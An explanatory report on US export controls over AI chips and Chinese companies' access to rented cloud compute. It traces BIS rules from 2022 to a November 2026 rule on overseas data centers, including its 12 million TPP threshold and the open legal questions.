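# Chinese companies' access to US cloud computing and what it means for export controls

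## Chip export controls and cloud computing: the background

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese companies. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government license to ship Nvidia's best processors to China, and for most of that time the government has denied these licenses by default. But a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them from a cloud provider, sending its software and data to a data center in Malaysia or Virginia and training its model there. In general, the rental did not require a license because no chip was transferred.

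US officials now treat remote access to chips as a way around the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release of November 15, describes a new rule as a way to stop companies from evading the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is now the agency's term for AI, following an executive order.) Before that rule, almost no restrictions limited Chinese access to US cloud computing. That is still the case for data centers inside the United States, but no longer for those abroad.

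### Who controls exports, and how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which items need a license, and for which destinations, buyers and uses. Most of the agency's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes between two parties inside a foreign country. Cloud computing is hard to fit into these categories because a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Virginia does not obviously receive an item.

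A license permits a particular transaction. How restrictive a license requirement is depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of approval, most applicants can expect to succeed. Under a presumption of denial, applicants have to overcome a default refusal, so the requirement comes close to a ban in practice. Case-by-case review has no default and gives officials the most discretion.

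BIS can require a license for exports to particular companies by putting them on its Entity List. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Factories that make chips for these companies need a license before sending them the finished chips, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a note from the US trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

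Most of the chip controls apply by country. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately each time.

If export controls depended only on the delivery address, a company in Shenzhen could evade them by having its Singapore subsidiary place the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore applies a headquarters test, introduced for AI chips in 2023, which treats a buyer as Chinese if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS issued that January, still cited credible public reporting of Chinese companies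 that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The test also governed only who could receive a chip, so it did not cover a subsidiary that rented the use of one.

### Measuring chips

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the operation's bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely by doing less precise arithmetic.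 Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, has been enough to put a data center chip under the strictest controls.

To add up different kinds of chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google holds around 5 million H100e of compute (computing power for training or running AI models), roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of those H100e come from Google's own TPU chips rather than from Nvidia chips.

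The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory, the network that connects chips in a cluster, and the software developers need to use them well. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and so counts as exactly one H100e, but it is much better at running large models because it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and reads from it about 40% faster. The unit is even less reliable for comparing chips from different manufacturers. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by rated speed, but warns that rated speed may not reflect real-world performance.

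### How companies rent compute

Renting compute is normal in the AI industry, including for American companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies: OpenAI primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

The operator of a data center owns the chips and keeps them powered, cooled and connected. A customer who wants to train a large model reserves a cluster, which can mean thousands of linked chips for a year or more. Customers with smaller needs rent chips by the hour. Very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are usually called neoclouds. Customers can also rent from a reseller that buys capacity in bulk from either kind of company. The operator may then know only the reseller, and the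 company whose software runs on the chips may not appear in the operator's contracts.

In all these cases, the customer gets infrastructure as a service (IaaS), raw computing capacity on which it runs its own software. It can train a new model from scratch and take away the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A person who types a question into a chatbot also uses chips in a distant data center, but the provider decides which finished model runs, and the user gets only its answers. The argument over Chinese access to the cloud is mostly about IaaS, because renting a cluster can replace owning one.

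### Three meanings of "US cloud"

People use "US cloud" for three different arrangements, and whether Chinese access is restricted depends on which of them they mean.

Chinese companies can still rent computing power from data centers in the US, such as Amazon's in Virginia, with almost no restriction from the chip controls. The chips do not leave the country, so there is no shipment for an export license to cover, whoever uses them.

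US companies also run data centers abroad, such as Microsoft's in Japan. BIS can regulate the shipment of chips to these sites. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license for such shipments if they know the data center will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China.

"US cloud" can also include foreign companies' data centers that use US chips, such as one a Malaysian firm runs with Nvidia servers. The term is a stretch here, since an American company may have no part in running them, but these data centers are relevant because the EAR apply to the chips wherever they are. The same November 2026 requirement covers their operators. Some face a further requirement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,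 Thailand or Brazil. It exempts companies with US headquarters if they meet reporting conditions.

### Controls on chip sales since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China and on the equipment used to make such chips. BIS (2023) later said the purpose was to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, all of which could be improved with the help of AI models trained on these chips. The 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that had slower connections but about the same speed at AI arithmetic.

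In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping connection speed as a criterion. It also extended the license requirement to more countries. BIS now reviewed applications for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, and for companies headquartered there, with a presumption of denial. It reviewed most applications for the other countries with a presumption of approval. Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later.

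In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the most ambitious of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any user in any country, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Officials would have weighed the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of compute and the security measures the recipient agreed to. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, amid protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes a long period of confusion afterwards about which parts were still valid, because some had restated older guidance. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

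The January 2026 rule on the H200 loosened the controls. President Trump had said in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales of the chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's newer B200 is far above the TPP limit, at roughly 36,000.

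The conditions require the exporter to certify that US customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory with US headquarters must also test samples of the chips in the United States. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips pass through the United States on the way to China and incur a 25% tariff there.

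Some of the conditions concern remote access, which means using a chip over a network without owning it or taking delivery of it. The company that receives the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who each customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The receiving facility must also manage and limit the infrastructure as a service (IaaS) it offers. BIS was therefore already regulating chip rental in January 2026, but only as a condition on chips bound for China. This rule placed no such condition on a data center in Malaysia with faster chips and Chinese customers.

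Under the rule, BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries. A company in Shenzhen could apply for H200s to use at home with some chance of approval, but its subsidiary in Singapore could expect a refusal. Renting therefore remained much easier than buying for a Chinese company that wanted compute outside China.

### What Chinese companies can buy now

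On paper, Chinese companies can buy many US chips. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for them, out of 3.4 million that applicants requested, according to licensing records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries account for 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months.

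Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, Chinese restrictions were as much of an obstacle as American ones. China had begun to admit the chips case by case under its own import licenses. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

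On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and that its forecast included no more sales of them. She gave no reason. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If that quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all of those chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or the stockpile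 is smaller than reported.

The presumption of denial still applies to any chip faster than those in the January 2026 rule. In practice, a Chinese company can lawfully train models on Nvidia's newer processors only by renting them.

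## Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

Chinese companies could rent chips without a license because the EAR control items, meaning commodities, software and "technology" (information needed to develop, make or use a product). A license requirement normally arises when somebody exports, reexports or transfers an item. In 2009 BIS took the view that a company renting out computing capacity does none of these things, because it provides a service. Chinese customers can still rent chips in Virginia because of that view.

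### Export, reexport and transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export in three parts. The main one covers any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The other two can apply even when nothing is shipped. A company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone in the United States who transfers control of certain satellites to a foreign person has also exported them.

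Under the spacecraft clause, handing over control counts as an export. BIS could have written a similar clause for computers, but the definition does not include one.

The definition of a reexport follows the same pattern. It includes shipments between foreign countries as well as releases of technology or source code to a national of a third country, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user.

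When a customer in Shanghai logs in to an H100 in Virginia, the chip stays in its rack, so nobody has shipped or transmitted it. Only the customer's program, data and results cross the border. The operator has not released the technology behind the chip either, since using an H100 does not show the customer how to make one. Because the chip is in the United States, there can be no reexport or in-country transfer.

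The reasoning is less secure for a data center in Malaysia. Logging in remotely does not move the chips, but a new end use or end user is enough for an in-country transfer, and it is unclear who the end user of a rented chip is. If a company from Shanghai leases the chips, the lease itself could be a transfer if the end user is the customer, but not if it is the operator. BIS did not discuss this point in either of its main opinions on cloud computing, from 2009 and 2014.

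### What BIS told cloud companies

An advisory opinion is the agency's written answer to a company that asks how the rules apply to its business. In October 2008 a company asked about cloud computing and "grid" computing, which combines the power of many computers in different places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the user any commodity, software or technology.

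The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of the results a customer computed and took home, because the customer got the main benefit. BIS added that a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. Under the opinion, then, nobody had an exporter's duties unless the provider acted as the customer's agent.

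The exemption covered the computing capacity, but not everything that might come with it. Sending the customer software to install was an export unless the software was publicly available. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* warns that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's computer to speed up the service, perhaps without the user noticing, and that this also counts as sending it. Under the 2009 opinion, unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting counted as technology. A Virginia operator could therefore rent out a cluster without a license but need one before its engineers taught a Chinese customer to run it, if the lessons included controlled know-how.

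The company had also asked about License Exception APP, which lets exporters ship certain computers without an individual license. One of its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, whether physically or over a network. So BIS was already regulating remote access in 2009 through a condition on hardware that had left the country, much as it did with the H200 in January 2026. BIS decided that the condition applied to cloud providers unless customers drew on a changing pool of machines and nobody could tell who was using which. That reasoning would hardly apply to a customer who reserves several thousand linked chips for a year. The condition would not have affected Chinese customers in any case, because China was not among the five countries.

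Two more opinions followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list, *Advisory Opinions*, dates the first, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports," to January 11, 2011. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that, under this opinion, a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

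In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security found that letting customers run an application on a US server without downloading it was not an export of software. This held even for certain encryption programs used by foreign governments, although sending those governments a copy could have required a license. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the account of how companies could sell cloud services abroad without export licenses.

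Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* argues that this is strange, because a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were installed at home. Likewise, BIS restricts the H100 because of what people can compute with it, and a remote user can compute the same things as an owner.

BIS treats controlled information differently from chips. Under a 2016 amendment that Latham & Watkins describe, a company can store controlled technology on a foreign server without exporting it, if the data has strong end-to-end encryption and the company does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the password or key. There is some logic in the difference, since a password lets someone copy a blueprint but not a chip. But a company that wants to train a model needs the chip's output,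 which it can get by renting.

The government has not always followed the 2014 reasoning for software either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two new Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). It lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discussed the controls as unprecedented. If using software on a company's server is not an export, it is hard to see how an ordinary export license requirement could apply to people who only send questions to a hosted model. The restrictions covered models and not chip rental, but they suggest that the government did not feel bound by its old opinions when it saw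 an urgent risk.

The opinions were not a complete set of rules. Latham & Watkins note that the opinions depend on particular facts and deal with the duties of providers, not of users. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In the situation it considered, customers stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", and the provider could not see what they ran. Training a large model on a reserved cluster is a rather different use.

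Still, specialists treated the 2009 view as the general position. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Latham & Watkins had written much the same in March, though it said only that the controls "generally" did not prevent countries of concern from using the chips remotely. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, base their argument on the same reading of the law.

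### The limits that did apply

Even in 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered some cloud computing subject to control. Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports for dangerous uses and to dangerous users, and § 744.6 also restricts the activities of US persons, which include US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States. As BIS described the section in 2009, a US person needed a license for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed that renting out computing capacity was such a service. An operator in Virginia who knew that a customer in China was designing missiles on the operator's servers therefore needed a license, even though no item was being exported.

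The reach of this restriction depends on the word "knew". In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the restriction could apply to a provider without proof, but the provider did need some reason to suspect the customer. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 had said it could not see what its customers ran, and BIS did not tell it to look. A provider with thousands of customers and no duty to ask where they came from would rarely learn enough for the restriction to apply.

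BIS addressed AI training directly in its policy statement of May 13, 2025, which it described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It named three activities that could need a license:

- shipping advanced chips to a company that rents them out, such as a foreign IaaS provider
- transferring chips that such a provider already has, through a change in end use or end user
- any support or service by a US person that may assist the training of a model

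In each case the training has to be for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The sentence introducing the list requires a license only when there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, which in the EAR means the intelligence and reconnaissance units of the armed forces. Without that sentence, the list would seem to require a license for nearly all training on behalf of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring read the statement narrowly, as an application of prohibitions that already existed. On that reading, a provider could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without a license even if it knew who the retailer was.

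The statement still made the business riskier. BIS said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons and military-intelligence uses in China. It told companies not to "self-blind", meaning deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts, and pointed them to a list of warning signs. Anyone who ignored those signs could later find it hard to deny knowing that such uses were highly probable. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had not violated the EAR. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the statement as a warning especially for foreign data centers that Chinese clients might use.

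Financial sanctions are a separate system, run by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). They can cover services, so a provider can violate them without exporting anything. Morgan Lewis (2012) advised that OFAC would probably want to be sure that US providers did not supply cloud services to blocked persons or to anyone in certain countries, such as Syria. China is not under a countrywide embargo, so the sanctions matter only for Chinese companies and individuals that OFAC has blocked, and for companies that blocked persons own by half or more. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a provider that did not know its customer was blocked, so providers have good reason to check names against OFAC's list. The Entity List is separate, and a company can be on it without being blocked.

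### Four cases from October 2026

Suppose that in October 2026, the month before the new rule, a startup in Hangzhou rented 2,000 H100s in Virginia for three months to train a language model. The startup was on no US list and had no military customers. Neither it nor the operator of the chips would have needed a license. The EAR did not limit how many chips a Chinese customer could rent in the United States, or how fast those chips could be.

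The startup could also take the finished weights home. The AI Diffusion Rule would have complicated this for some models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that an IaaS provider could in some circumstances have been aiding and abetting a violation, so it should have asked whether the customer intended to export the model and applied for a license if one was required. But BIS never enforced that rule. The Virginia operator therefore only had to make sure that the startup was not under sanctions, and to stop or seek a license if it learned that the model was for weapons or military intelligence.

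The rental itself did not count as an export even if the customer was on the Entity List, which names companies that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The list restricts sending items to a company, and under the 2009 reasoning the cloud operator sent none. A listed company could therefore, in principle, rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without a license, even though it needed one to buy an ordinary American laptop.

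Supplying software or manuals with the rented computing power was more of a problem. For many Chinese companies on the Entity List, the license requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. An operator would therefore need a license to send them an unpublished software tool or manual that it could freely send to the startup. The reason for a listing could also count as a warning sign, so an operator that rented to a company listed for its work on missiles would have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. That rule had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so during the suspension the restrictions did not automatically apply to subsidiaries.

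The law was much stricter when a Chinese company wanted to own its chips. If the company's Malaysian subsidiary ordered H100s for its own data center, the exporter needed a license and could expect a refusal. This requirement came from the headquarters test, which BIS had introduced in November 2023 as a control on end users. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the test, for these chips, into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS decided not to enforce that rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the headquarters test had lapsed too.

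In mid-2026, BIS clarified that the test still applied to advanced chips sent anywhere outside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the guidance did not require genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing chips already in place, at least until further notice. This helped them because the EAR forbid companies to proceed with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred, and servicing chips that had arrived without a required license might have broken that rule each time.

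Finally, suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners bought the H100s and rented them to the same Chinese parent. The seller did not need a license to ship them to Malaysia because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement and had not yet added one for Malaysia, which it did in November, as Morrison Foerster explains. Renting the chips out was a service, not an export. The parent could therefore train the same model on the same type of chip, in the same city, as long as someone else owned the hardware.

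This was the accepted view, but an exporter could be less sure of it than an operator in Virginia could. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implied that a new customer could be a new end user when it mentioned transfers of chips that an IaaS provider already holds. The headquarters test also applies to chips that are "for" a Chinese company. If the Malaysian operator had promised the whole cluster to one Chinese customer before ordering it, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start. However, BIS presented its November 2026 license requirement for overseas data centers with Chinese customers as a new control that extended the existing ones, which would have been unnecessary if renting had already needed a license. But Morrison Foerster report that the same rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier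 data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, so BIS may not accept that all of them were lawful.

In October 2026, almost nothing restricted an ordinary Chinese commercial customer's access to US cloud computing. Customers who rented chips rather than buying them faced no license requirement based on their nationality, the speed of the chips or the amount of compute. The prohibitions that did exist concerned weapons, military intelligence and people under sanctions. Except for the sanctions, they depended on what the provider knew about its customers, and BIS had told providers in 2009 that they did not even need to ask customers their nationality.

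## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if they know it will supply a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The requirement is in § 744.24, a new section of the EAR. It applies to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, whether that is the manufacturer, a distributor or the data center's operator.

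BIS controls the delivery of a chip and makes the license depend on who will use the chip afterwards, as it had done on a smaller scale with the H200 in January 2026. It did not redefine renting a chip as an export. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the agency's 2009 position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Because the control applies to delivery, BIS has nothing to license when Chinese customers use a chip that nobody ships or transfers abroad.

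### Which chips and customers the rule covers

The requirement covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, when companies ship it separately. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally free a foreign-made product from US control if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. The requirement therefore covers a server that a Taiwanese company builds around American chips. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies the EAR to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

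A supplier needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the data center's Chinese business at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, being aware that such business is highly probable counts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. In 2009 the bureau told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask about nationality. An overseas operator that still does not ask may now find it hard to buy chips, because its suppliers will want that information.

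The headquarters test decides which customers count as Chinese, and the rule treats companies from Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5 the same way. The place of incorporation makes no difference, so Alibaba and Tencent do not escape the rule by having parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The restrictions apply wherever abroad the data center is, so they cover one in Japan or Norway whose customers have their headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them more narrowly, as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries themselves.

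BIS expects companies' due diligence to go beyond the headquarters test and cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places, so a supplier would have to ask about a Chinese investor's minority stake in a Singapore company. The stake alone would not trigger the license requirement if the company and its ultimate parent really had their headquarters in Singapore. A startup that moved its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore might therefore escape the requirement, unless BIS could show that its real headquarters was still in Shenzhen.

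On paper, using a reseller does not avoid the requirement, which covers "direct or indirect" access and compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. If a Malaysian operator leases its cluster to a reseller in Singapore, which rents it to a company in Hangzhou, the Hangzhou company still counts as a customer. The word "for" also seems to cover a contractor outside China that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

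The limit also applies when the customer isn't training a model, because BIS says it is restricting computing power on a scale that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A Chinese company that uses a data center in Malaysia only to serve a chatbot to Indonesian users can therefore take the operator over the limit.

### How much compute is "significant"

The license requirement begins above 12 million TPP, added up over the chips to which the Chinese customers have access. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

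12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit is the same for the H200, because TPP ignores its extra memory. Newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (2,250 × 16). About 333 of them reach the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in a 72-chip rack called the GB200 NVL72, and rates each of those chips slightly higher, at about 2,500 trillion operations. Each chip therefore has a TPP of 40,000, which puts the limit at 300 chips. Four racks, with 288 chips, stay just under the threshold, and a fifth exceeds it.

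The later Blackwell Ultra chips reach the limit with even fewer chips, because BIS calculates TPP using whichever number format gives the highest result. In Nvidia's racks, each chip performs up to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 60,000, so the limit is 200 chips. Yet these chips are hardly faster than the older Blackwell chips at the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have long used for training.

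A customer can still do substantial training below the threshold. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do AI arithmetic about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 760 H100s. V3 was close to the best models of its time, but the leading developers now train on far larger clusters. TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips the customers can use at once but not for how long.

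It is less clear whether an operator has to add up its Chinese customers' compute. BIS refers in one passage to data centers that supply compute to "companies" headquartered in the listed places, and in another to access for "an entity". Suppose an operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese startups. Together they use about 15.8 million TPP, but each uses only 1.6 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers from the listed places from the compute that serves everyone else. That advice makes most sense if the total counts, and a cautious operator would assume that it does.

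BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole, so spreading customers over several linked sites does not avoid the threshold. Two sites that each give Chinese customers 500 H100s supply about 7.9 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million together, which puts them over the limit only if they are linked. This affects large cloud companies most, since they usually run groups of sites as a single service. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way compute is added up as key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

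A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, from each of several unconnected operators. It could run finished models well this way, because each cluster can answer users' requests by itself, but training one large model across the clusters would work badly. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and connections between distant sites are slow. If the operators built faster links to make such training practical, their sites might count as linked.

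### Data centers that already have their chips

A data center can take on Chinese customers long after its chips arrive. If an operator in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local companies and signs a contract with a Hangzhou startup in 2027, the contract changes the chips' end use. The EAR treat such a change inside a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even though no chips move. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a license if the new service exceeds the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase, such as one that later took over the site.

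For large customers, the rule answers the question BIS left open in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. Taking on a new remote customer can count as a transfer, even though the operator only provides a service.

Operators that were supplying this much compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A pending application is not enough. The schedule is tight because the EAR allow the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application, and some delays do not count toward that limit.

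BIS says that operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS intends to cut them off from new chips rather than treat each further day of service as a violation. This would fit the rule, since an operator that keeps serving an existing customer neither ships a chip nor changes how one is used. Some operators might accept the penalty. A company with a full data center and a long lease to a Chinese customer could decide that the lease is worth more than its next order of chips, although most cloud companies need new chips every year or two to stay competitive.

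### What BIS may approve and what it exempts

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. BIS presumes that it will deny a license if Tencent's Singapore subsidiary orders B200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but not if a Malaysian company orders the same chips to rent them to Tencent. So even under the new rule, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting Nvidia's newest chips abroad than of buying them. The size of that advantage depends on how officials use their discretion, since they could refuse nearly every application.

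The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as models that could help to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

The exemption could be large, because recommendation is central to the business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba and uses many chips. It is also hard to police, because recommender systems and language models run on the same hardware and do similar arithmetic, and an operator that rents out raw capacity does not normally see which of them a customer is running. If the customer switches from recommending videos to training a language model, the end use changes and the operator needs a license, but the operator may learn of the switch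 only if the customer reports it.

### Why data centers in the United States fall outside

The rule does not require a license to deliver chips to a data center in Virginia, even though BIS applies it to chips for data centers "wherever located" that serve companies with Chinese headquarters. The license is for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a delivery to Virginia is none of these. If the chips come from a warehouse in California, for example, they never leave the country, so they are not exported. If the operator later finds a Chinese customer for them, that is not an in-country transfer either, because in the EAR the term applies only inside a foreign country.

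TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced processors in Taiwan, and other companies often build them into servers there or in Mexico. Their foreign origin does not matter, because a shipment from either place to Virginia is an import, not a reexport.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule in terms that fit this reading. The summary refers to restrictions on "overseas data centers", and the background section refers to computing power in "foreign data centers". The BIS press release says the rule is meant to prevent evasion through third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also describes the controls as covering certain "foreign data center activities". "Wherever located" therefore means anywhere abroad, including in the closest US allies.

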